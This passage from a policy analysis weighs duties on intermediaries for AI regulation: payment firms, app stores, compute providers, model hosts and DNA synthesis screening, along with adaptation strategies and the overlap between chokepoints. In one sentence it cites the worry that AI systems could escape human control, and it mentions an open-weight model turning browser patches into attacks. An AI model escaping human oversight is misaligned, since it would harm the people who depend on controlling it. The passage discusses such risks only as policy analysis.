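The reverse had happened in Italy in January 2025, when the DeepSeek app disappeared from both stores. Pasquale Stanzione, the head of the country's privacy authority, told ANSA (2025) that he didn't know whether his office had caused it. The app had therefore disappeared in one EU country without any known order, but stayed available in another after a formal notice.

### What these channels reach

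The table compares four kinds of user.

| User | App store | Card payments | Search and advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who installs an undressing app on a phone | Yes | Only if the user pays | Often |
| A subscriber to an undressing website | No | Usually, unless the site takes cryptocurrency | Often |
| A hobbyist who downloads free weights and runs them at home | No | No | Sometimes |
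| A company that buys AI services under contract | Rarely | Rarely, since it can pay by bank transfer | Rarely |

Regulating these channels is therefore a suitable way to address harms that come from mass use, such as sexual deepfakes and unsafe companion chatbots. A small group that wants to build a weapon doesn't need an app store and may never buy anything from an AI company.

Users can also change channels if they have a reason to. When Apple removed the Russian social network VKontakte and the messenger Max in June 2026, new installations on iPhones stopped, and the Russian government advised people to use Android phones (WinFuture, *Apple sperrt russische Apps*, 2026). A teenager looking for an undressing app is less likely to buy another phone, so removal may work better against some products than others.

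A more direct method for organisations is to control what they buy and run. An American order published in October 2026 requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). It also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security issued the order under a 2018 law on federal purchasing, which gives the department no power over private companies' own use.

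### Lawful sellers without a hearing

Payment firms can cut off a lawful business without a hearing. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps may freeze or close sex workers' accounts whether or not the work is legal, although American law doesn't require them to. Banks that close such accounts often keep the money in them. Outsiders don't know exactly how the firms choose which accounts to freeze or close, but keywords in payment notes may be a factor.

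The same firms can miss the harmful sellers. In 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, a spokesman for an adult-industry trade association says that nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses it surveyed said the payment processor Stripe had banned them. He complains that Stripe was meanwhile profiting from AI platforms that exploited sex workers' images. Civitai's ban also removed lawful material, because it covered innocent portraits as well as sexual ones.

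Defenders of payment pressure can point to the victims it helps. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, which criticises similar pressure on the games site Itch.io, accepts that people were using some of Civitai's models to cause harm. Defenders can also argue that a private firm may choose its customers, but this argument is weak when a few card networks dominate, because a seller they all reject has few other ways to take money online.

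A better reply is that legislators could supply the missing process. They could limit the duty to products that are already illegal, such as those under the EU's undressing ban, and have a court or regulator name each seller. The payment firm would then have to give the seller reasons and a way to appeal. App developers in the EU already have such rights against stores under the Digital Services Act, but the Act does not cover payment firms when they only process payments.

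A seller who expects to lose a hearing can open a new account under another name before it ends. Legislators could let a regulator order a two-week hold on payments while a judge reviews the evidence. A mistaken hold on a lawful seller who takes €10,000 a month would delay or lose about €4,700 of sales. The state could compensate sellers for mistaken holds, which would give officials a reason to test the product before ordering one.

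## The case against relying on intermediaries

Hearings and compensation would protect some lawful sellers, but two groups object to relying on intermediaries at all. Civil libertarians and defenders of open models don't want private firms to watch their customers and decide whom to serve. Supporters of *societal adaptation* expect dangerous capabilities to spread no matter what duties the law puts on developers or intermediaries, and would put more effort into making society harder to harm.

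### What liability does to small customers

A firm that has to pay for its customers' wrongdoing has a financial reason to refuse people who are almost certainly innocent. Suppose a cloud company earns $200 a year from a hobbyist and would owe $50 million if a customer used its chips to prepare a catastrophic attack. If there is a one in 100,000 chance that this hobbyist is planning one, the expected penalty is $500, so the company is better off closing the account. It would keep a corporate customer worth $5 million a year even if that customer were a hundred times as likely to do harm, because the expected penalty would be only $50,000.

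Intermediaries that face liability are most likely to refuse customers who pay little, even harmless ones. Payment firms have already removed lawful material along with harmful material, mostly without a legal duty. The alternative to refusing customers is to collect their names, keep logs and ask what each project is for. But a journalist who uses rented chips to analyse leaked documents has good reason not to disclose that work.

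The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that people will misuse AI but warns that extraordinary controls are extremely burdensome. It compares them to controls on nuclear weapons, which have required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, whereas people can copy a published model without any such material. The comparison is a weaker argument against checks on very large training runs, which still need thousands of chips.

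These objections are stronger against some duties than others. A cloud company with open-ended liability for whatever its customers do has to guess who is dangerous, and has a reason to drop hobbyists. Neither problem arises if the company only has to verify and record customers above a high threshold.

### The July 2026 letter, and why Microsoft also wants customer checks

The competition argument appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by August 3. Signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Hugging Face, as well as open-source groups such as Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation.

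According to the letter, open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

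Waiting for clear evidence of harm is hard to accept when the harm can't be reversed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting could be a serious mistake. They would permit open release only where there is credible evidence that the developer and others can mitigate the risks.

The letter does not mention customer checks or the liability of hosts, so it is not direct evidence that its signatories oppose a fallback regime. Many of the signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face, are intermediaries. Such firms can earn money when customers run open models on their computers. This helps explain why so many of them support the argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

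Microsoft publishes the letter on its own website and also wants cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI. These positions are compatible because the letter is about what developers may publish, while customer checks are about who may rent large amounts of computing power. A legislature could leave publication unrestricted and still require a verified identity from anyone who rents a thousand chips for three months. Neither rule would restrict a start-up that adapts an open model on eight chips.

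The combination also suits a large cloud company. A compliance team that costs $1 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a provider with sales of $10 million, and 0.001% of the revenue of one with sales of $100 billion. The gap would be smaller in practice if the trigger were high, since a small provider may have no customers above it. But if the government set the trigger low enough to catch people who strip safeguards from models, nearly every provider would need such a team, and the start-ups and universities championed in the letter would face the checks. Customer checks are also a precaution taken before anyone has demonstrated harm, so Microsoft can't consistently apply the letter's standard to them.

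### Avoid, defend, remedy

Supporters of adaptation care more about how long a rule will work than about who bears its burden. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. Climate policy similarly distinguishes cutting emissions from building sea walls.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain of five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI regulation acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the last three. The table gives examples from the paper.

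| Kind of adaptation | What it reduces | Phishing for a company's secrets | Cyberattack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make staff names and contact details harder to get | Agree with other countries to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Initial harm, if the use happens | Train staff, flag suspect emails, limit access to secrets | Use AI to find and patch flaws first |
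| Remedy | Wider effects, if the harm happens | Plant false documents among the real ones | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

The case for acting late in the chain rests on falling training costs, which also make compute thresholds go out of date. As costs fall, a rule set at a fixed level of capability would apply to ever smaller organisations and perhaps eventually to individual citizens, which Bernardi and colleagues call impractical and undesirable. Restrictions on models also block good uses, such as disease research.

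Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to other regulation. Two of them, Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung, also helped write the proposals for compute providers and downstream developers described earlier. Adaptation needs some of the same information as other regulation, because people can't prepare for a capability they don't know is coming. The paper recommends early warnings such as reports on computing use and the registration of large training runs. A compute provider's records could therefore help people prepare even if the government never used them to stop anyone.

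### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) against trying to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. She accepted that AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that some people would attempt them, but she expected falling training costs to defeat any permanent restriction.

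Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The rules would become more invasive and less effective. The same would happen to know-your-customer rules whose threshold has to fall with each improvement in training methods.

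The alternative is to use what Toner calls an *adaptation buffer*, the period between when a leading model first has a capability and when almost anyone can get it. In that time, governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help operators of power grids and hospitals rework their security, and get the newest models' abilities into common defensive software. To protect against disease, they can screen DNA orders, develop antivirals that work on many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and expand monitoring for outbreaks.

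To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers could delay open releases of new capabilities and researchers could forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make a biological weapon. Toner also accepts controls that apply only to the most advanced systems. Export controls on chips can limit how many organisations build the largest computing clusters, even though they can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement. This position is consistent with compute providers checking the largest training runs, but not with trying to supervise every later copy of an old capability.

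The argument covers deliberate misuse by people. Toner is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA screening is a good test of adaptation because it could block a biological attack whichever AI model the attacker used. The Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains that DNA synthesis uses chemicals or enzymes to build sequences from scratch. Laboratories often order sequences from specialist companies online, and some now own benchtop machines that make them on site.

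A company that screens an order checks both the customer and the sequence. Software compares stretches of the order with known genomes. Under a 2024 US framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a stretch was a "sequence of concern" if its best match was a pathogen or toxin on an official control list. Stretches identical to DNA in an unregulated organism were exempt, since harmless organisms can share DNA with dangerous ones. The framework initially used stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA.

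AI has made this comparison less reliable, because a design tool can produce a sequence that works like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, describes a Google DeepMind prototype that watermarks AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A watermark can help a supplier recognise designs from cooperative toolmakers, but not designs from tools that don't add one. People who run their own copy of an open tool might also be able to switch the watermark off.

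### How much of the market the rules cover

American guidance on screening dates from 2010 and was at first voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out. Recipients of federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from approved suppliers. An approved supplier must:

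- put every order of 50 or more nucleotides through screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

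The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), worries that someone could avoid the 50-nucleotide limit by splitting an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules leave out benchtop machines already in use and other ways of altering DNA.

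None of these accounts gives the share of sales that suppliers now screen. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a target for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

Even a market close to those targets would let some dangerous orders through. Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen their orders, and 72 of those would catch a dangerous one. A buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 28% chance of getting the order filled, and a buyer who tries three has about a 63% chance. Reporting refused orders lowers these odds, because the first refusal may bring in the police. Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave buyers unsure which suppliers are lax.

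Many of the firms concerned want a law that covers the whole market. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter in June from manufacturers of synthetic DNA and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The manufacturers' support is more telling because they would bear the cost, whereas the AI companies have an interest in sharing responsibility for biological risk with another industry. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* explains why manufacturers might want a mandate. Each firm pays for its own screening while the security benefits go to society as a whole, so a careful firm can lose business to a careless one. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address this problem. The House bill, introduced on August 31, went to the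 Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

The European Union has no common screening rule yet. In its proposal for a Biotech Act, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission wrote that national screening rules are "divergent or absent". The Act would make screening mandatory and require sellers to verify who their customers are and why they need a product of concern, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* says it would also cover benchtop machines. But the proposal extends well beyond biosecurity, and in June 2026 ministers were split over its extension of drug monopolies, as Euronews reported in *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). That dispute could delay the screening rules, even though few people oppose them.

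American rules may spread faster than European ones. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty, to keep access to American customers. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself.

### Slow defences and lasting harms

American policy shows how slowly governments can adapt. President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 framework in May 2025, and the new policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months later. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six or seven months, less than a quarter of that time. The lag in biology may be longer, but Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide.

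Toner concedes that a buffer could be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Critics can reply to advocates of adaptation that any delay from developers and intermediaries then becomes more valuable. A compute provider that reports a large training run three months before release gives defenders three more months to prepare.

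Remedies have limits too, since insurance can pay for a hospital's lost records but nothing can bring back patients who die while its systems are down. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some damage may become permanent if a danger goes unchecked even briefly. In a pandemic, remedies mostly limit further deaths, which is why Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, whether the next outbreak is natural or deliberate.

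### Another intermediary, further from the model

DNA suppliers are intermediaries, and their duties closely resemble those that supporters of a fallback regime want for cloud companies. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme can include these duties under avoidance, which covers limiting access to resources that an attacker needs. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, puts DNA screening in its chapter on prevention and covers resilience in a separate chapter. So the best-developed example of adaptation supports duties on intermediaries, provided regulators choose firms close to the harm.

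A DNA supplier also has an important advantage over a model host as a gatekeeper, because it has to read a sequence to make it and can compare that sequence with known pathogens. A host can't check a file of weights in that way. Screening also intrudes less on customers than monitoring their use of a model would, because the supplier already has the order. The liberty objection still applies, since flagged customers may have to explain themselves to the FBI, but screening affects far fewer people than a duty to monitor chatbot users would.

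This approach works only where an attacker needs something that few firms sell. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to buy anything like that. Adapting to that threat means improving security at thousands of separate organisations, many of which don't have the staff to do it.

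## How much activity passes through each chokepoint

Supporters and critics of a fallback regime disagree partly about how much risky activity has to pass through a few firms. If most of it does, duties on those firms can work even when nobody can list the developers, but if people can easily avoid those firms, the duties mostly burden customers who would never have caused harm.

Market share measures how much activity passes through a firm when customers have no reason to avoid it. If a cloud company with 70% of the market starts checking its customers' identities, it will check about 70% of ordinary customers. But someone with something to hide can rent from a competitor that doesn't check, so the company may see none of the people legislators had in mind. A regulator therefore needs to know how many firms offer a service and how hard it is to do without them.

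### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google owned the most.

These figures cover chip ownership, but owners often rent their chips to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Customer checks would cover both developers. They would do much less at Google and Meta, which train leading models on their own chips, because Google would be checking itself and Meta has no cloud business.

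Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large company doing little besides AI development that owned most of the chips it used. Others may follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning hardware, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Each such purchase reduces the amount of training that compute providers can observe, but the loss is small as long as a named-developer regime already covers the buyers.

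Smaller clouds that specialise in renting out AI chips matter more for a fallback regime, because an unknown developer might prefer one. There seems to be no public figure for how fast they are growing. Epoch estimates that everyone outside the five giants held 29% of computing power at the end of 2025, down from 37%. That group also includes Chinese companies and developers with their own chips, so the smaller clouds' share must be below 29%. If the world's computing power tripled over the period, the amount held outside the five giants grew about 2.4-fold despite its smaller share.

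Microsoft rents chips from some of the small clouds and then rents those chips to its own customers. Only Microsoft knows who is running the job in these cases, so a law would have to specify which firm checks who that is.

How much the concentration of compute helps a regulator depends on the size of the job. A provider with 10,000 chips can't take on a training run that needs 32,000, but it could run eleven 900-chip jobs at once. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, small providers become able to supply it, and the giants' 71% share becomes less informative. An unlisted developer also doesn't have to outbid the leading companies for compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top developers together probably used less than half.

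### The fallback regime's own list

To enforce a law on compute providers, regulators must first identify them. This makes the fallback regime look a little circular, since its purpose is to regulate AI when there are too many developers to list.

For the largest training runs, regulators may have at least as many compute providers to oversee as developers. Epoch counted twelve developers with models above the European threshold. Four of the five American giants rent out chips, and adding CoreWeave, its competitors and the Chinese cloud companies could easily bring the number of providers to a dozen or more.

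Compute providers look like a better chokepoint for smaller jobs. At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, 900 chips cost $27 million to buy, against about $4 million to rent for three months. One set of chips can serve four such customers a year, so there are probably fewer suppliers than customers for these jobs. Providers are also easier to find than developers. They advertise, send invoices and occupy buildings with large electricity connections, whereas a developer may be a team of eight people who rent chips through an account.

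Model hosts have no comparable physical limit, because a site that shares files needs only storage and bandwidth. Hugging Face leads because it is convenient and so many others already use it. Strict rules could weaken that advantage, much as Civitai's rules drove many models to other sites. A regulator that starts with one host to supervise might have twenty a few years later, partly because of its own rules.

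Government policy outside the United States is increasing the number of compute providers and model hosts. Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026) describes countries that want to run AI on domestic hardware and depend less on foreign clouds. South Korea has named five national champions to build its own models. Each new national data centre or model library adds an intermediary under another government's jurisdiction.

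There are far too many deployers to list, but duties such as Colorado's don't depend on a list. The lists of app stores and card networks, by contrast, are short and have barely changed in years.

Regulators could apply the signpost method to the fallback regime too. They could track the number of providers able to supply a computing job large enough to trigger reporting, and the share of newly published large models that first appear on a host with legal duties. If the number rose quickly or the share fell, the fallback regime would be failing for the same reason as the original.

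### Downloads from one host

*Economies of Open Intelligence* calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for open-weight models since 2019, and analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another study of open models, also takes its main data from the site. Researchers treat Hugging Face as a stand-in for the whole field, which suggests that it dominates. But counts from one site don't measure activity on others, and Hugging Face warns that its data leave out private deployments, according to The AI Wire.

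Downloads from Hugging Face are concentrated in a small number of models. The company found in March 2026 that the 200 most popular models, 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. In *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman examined the 3,000 most popular models over the thirty days to July 9, 2026. The top ten received 24.8% of that group's downloads, and the top hundred received 53.4%.

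The most popular models are mostly small and harmless, even if a host could cover half of the activity by checking 200 of them. The most downloaded model in July was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can search them. It had 255 million downloads in thirty days. Only one of the top ten was labelled as a text generator. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for just 1% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire, so the models most likely to worry a safety regulator account for very few of the downloads.

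The small number of large models is more reassuring for a regulator. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻 on Hugging Face's summer figures, names only three American families of original models above 100 billion parameters from the first seven months of 2026. Even with the Chinese releases added, there are few enough that a host's staff could examine them one by one.

Copies of a banned model are harder for a host to remove than its official page. If the host removed only that page, users would still find plenty of other versions on the same site. Alibaba's own team published just 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its Qwen models to the GGUF format. People unaffiliated with a company or university made the models that accounted for 39% of Hugging Face's downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022.

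Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. If a government took three months to test a model and order its removal, most people who wanted the files would probably already have them.

Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used. Friedman explains that the site counts requests for certain files, and that many of those requests come from automated software. A downloaded model may never be run, or a company may use a single download to answer a billion questions.

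### Activity outside every chokepoint

People can run some models on their own hardware instead of renting compute. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In the first part of 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI.

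If those lags persisted, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in January 2027 would be available in an open-weight model by May. Sometime between July 2027 and January 2028, anyone with a good gaming computer could use it at home. The real delay may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for the tests that Epoch used.

Size is the main obstacle. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, enough to fill the memory of 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed the same way, needs 15 gigabytes and fits on one card. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much performance is lost with smaller models. On a combined index of many tests, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the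 leader, and the best that runs on one chip scored 23 points below.

For now, the strongest open-weight models usually need a server, which many people would have to rent. This gives the compute provider a customer record but little warning of misuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If the full $1,000 went on chips at $2 an hour each, it would rent eight of them for about two and a half days, and such an order would not stand out to a provider.

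Chips and services abroad are another gap. Stout recounts the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If the accusation is right, Moonshot used American-designed chips, but an American legal duty on cloud companies would have revealed this only if it also covered the firm in Thailand. Epoch's estimates of Chinese computing power exclude smuggled chips, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

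Ansari treats home computers as a limit on what his twenty mechanisms can cover. He finds that even the commercially available mechanisms work only if the deployer cooperates and the user is at most moderately skilled. After reviewing others' work on open-weight models, he concludes that controls on intermediaries are necessary but not enough.

### Whether a ban on an open-weight model could work

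In the Lawfare article *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on what the ban forbids.

A ban on publishing binds only developers within the government's reach, and it comes too late for weights that are already public. A ban on hosting binds a handful of large sites and cloud companies, which could comply within days. A ban on business use binds millions of companies, most of which would obey without being inspected because they have contracts, auditors and insurers to consider. A ban on possession would require the police to search private computers for copies of the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam,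 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, argues that barring companies from hosting or using an open-weight model would end most of its use. He was responding to the claim that such models are impossible to ban. MacCarthy's case for banning models that fail their tests rests on a similar point.

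A developer survey that Mozilla published in 2026 offers some evidence for Mollick's view. It found that 79% of respondents used open models, but that these reached finished products less often than closed models, by 12 percentage points. Respondents complained about the cost of computing power (27%) and the difficulty of deploying and hosting the models (23%). People who find it that hard to run a model will often pay a company to do it.

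Many requests to open models already pass through commercial services. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, were open-weight. On Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June, as 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. A government could order companies like these to drop a model. These figures don't show what share of all use such an order would end, because they come from commercial services and exclude private use.

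The weakness in both arguments is the step from use to harm. Suppose a model has a million users, of whom 100 intend serious harm. After a ban, 900,000 of the ordinary users switch to something else, but the 100 are more determined, and only 20 of them give up. Use has fallen by 90%, but the number of dangerous users has fallen by only 20%. The ban could still be worthwhile if the model's main danger is a hidden flaw that would affect every business running it, since most of those businesses would have stopped using it.

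If a hosting ban led American sites and cloud providers to drop a model worldwide, foreign governments that had adopted it for the sake of independence would lose their usual source of new versions. They would then have good reason to set up their own hosts, which would increase the number of intermediaries again.

### Five actors and four chokepoints

The table shows which intermediaries five different actors would normally deal with. A "yes" means only that the actor has to use the service, not that the firm providing it would notice anything wrong.

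| Actor | Compute provider | Model host | Separate deployer | Distribution channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up training a model on rented chips | Yes | Only if it publishes the weights | Only if other firms build on the model | Only if it sells to the public |
| Firm training in its own data centre | No | Only if it publishes the weights | Only if other firms build on the model | Only if it sells to the public |
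| Hobbyist modifying an open model | Sometimes, as a very small customer | Usually, to get the original and share the result | No | Rarely |
| Company using an open model in a product | Usually | Usually, at least once | No, because it is the deployer and has the duties itself | Often |
| Criminal running an open model privately | Sometimes, as a very small customer | Perhaps once, before anyone banned the model | No | Rarely |

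A company with a product is the easiest actor for regulators to reach and has the most to lose from breaking the law. It usually depends on at least two intermediaries and has duties of its own. Duties on compute providers work best for regulating start-ups, because a start-up has to rent chips before it has a model to publish.

A firm with its own data centre may escape all four if it keeps its model to itself. But it is hard to hide, because it has bought thousands of chips from one of a few suppliers and needs a great deal of power. Nvidia, the largest seller, gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI, and it knows who the others are or which server makers sold to them. A named-developer regime is better suited to regulating this firm than a fallback regime, which is a reason to keep the list of named developers after adopting the fallback.

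The criminal, by contrast, has no data centre to find, and their only unavoidable contact with an intermediary may be a months-old download that looked like thousands of others. The hobbyist leaves many more traces, mostly because they want other people to see their work.

### Why a second and third chokepoint may add little

Nobody expects one chokepoint to catch everyone, so a natural answer to these gaps is to use several. Suppose that three chokepoints each catch 40% of dangerous actors. If their misses are independent, meaning that escaping one makes an actor no more likely to escape another, the share who escape all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The three together catch

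1 − 0.6^3 = 78.4%

But if the same people escape every time, the second and third chokepoints catch only people the first already caught, so the total stays at 40%.

The true figure is probably between these. The table illustrates this with 100 dangerous actors, 50 careless and 50 careful. In one version, each chokepoint catches 70% of the careless actors and 10% of the careful ones. In a harsher version, it catches 80% of the careless actors and none of the careful ones. A single chokepoint catches 40 of the 100 in both versions. The table assumes that misses are independent within each group.

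| How the misses overlap | One chokepoint | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for everyone | 40% | 64% | 78% | 87% |
| 70% of careless and 10% of careful actors caught each time | 40% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| 80% of careless and no careful actors caught each time | 40% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| The same actors escape every time | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the harsher version, going from one chokepoint to three raises the total by only ten points, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Each new set of duties burdens ordinary customers about as much as the last, so the case for adding another gets steadily weaker.

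Some of the activity that avoids one chokepoint probably avoids others too. Someone who runs a model they downloaded earlier on a computer at home needs neither a cloud company nor a separate deployer. Intermediaries may also rely on the same information. If every host and cloud company checks names against one government list, a person missing from that list will pass every check.

Ownership can have the same effect. Google rents out chips, runs an app store and a search engine, and sells advertising. In August 2026 the payment company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, according to Mozilla, which would put a payment chokepoint and a major route to AI models under one management. If one division of such a company judges a customer to be safe, the others may accept that judgement without checking for themselves.

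An extra chokepoint is useful to the extent that it catches actors the others miss. Suppose that all 100 actors in the harsher version want to make a pathogen and need to order DNA. Three AI chokepoints catch about 50 of them, and a fourth of the same kind would catch fewer than one more. A DNA supplier that caught 40% of the careful actors would add 20, whichever models they had used.

Regulators could estimate the overlap from past cases by recording, after each serious incident, which intermediaries the offender had used and which could have refused service. Even twenty cases would give some idea of whether the same people were evading every intermediary. However, the estimate would be too optimistic, because investigators mostly learn about offenders careless enough to get caught.

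## Whether an intermediary can recognise a dangerous model or customer

An intermediary can fail to notice a dangerous model or customer. Its staff have to pick out the dangerous ones from a much larger number of harmless ones, and even an accurate test can do this badly.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a host has 2 million models, 200 of them dangerous, and uses a test that catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would catch 190 dangerous models and flag about 20,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged models would be dangerous, and a host that removed them all would take down about 105 harmless models for each dangerous one.

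A more sensitive test would hardly help, since catching all 200 would add only ten correct alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 18,000 false alarms. The table shows other ways to improve the result.

| Method | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all 2 million models | 190 | 19,998 | 0.9% |
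| A second, independent test of everything flagged, with the same accuracy | 181 | 200 | 47% |
| A second test that clears only half of the false alarms | 181 | 9,999 | 1.8% |
| One test on the 2,000 most capable models, if 100 of them are dangerous | 95 | 19 | 83% |

A second test is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both tests react to detailed discussion of viruses, both will flag a model built for vaccine researchers. Narrowing the search works better and costs less, but here it leaves 100 dangerous models unexamined. That may be acceptable for weapons, where the most capable models matter most, but not for undressing tools, which can be small.

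A test can be useful even when what it looks for is rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scanner that detects malicious code by loading a model file in isolation and monitoring its effects on the computer. The researchers ran it on 77,974 files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. A scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would also have flagged about 780 harmless files. On a smaller test set, five rival scanners wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 42.5% of the harmless files.

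The scanner does well because a harmless model does not need to connect to a stranger's server while loading. A model's ability to help with a weapon has no such outward sign. Even the scanner's number of misses is unknown, because the researchers manually checked only the files it flagged.

### A list of files or a judgement about capability

If a government gives a host a list of 200 banned files, the host only has to compare the fingerprints of its files with those on the list. A harmless file will almost never match, and the staff don't need to know any biology. Any mistakes are in the list, which officials can correct once for every host.

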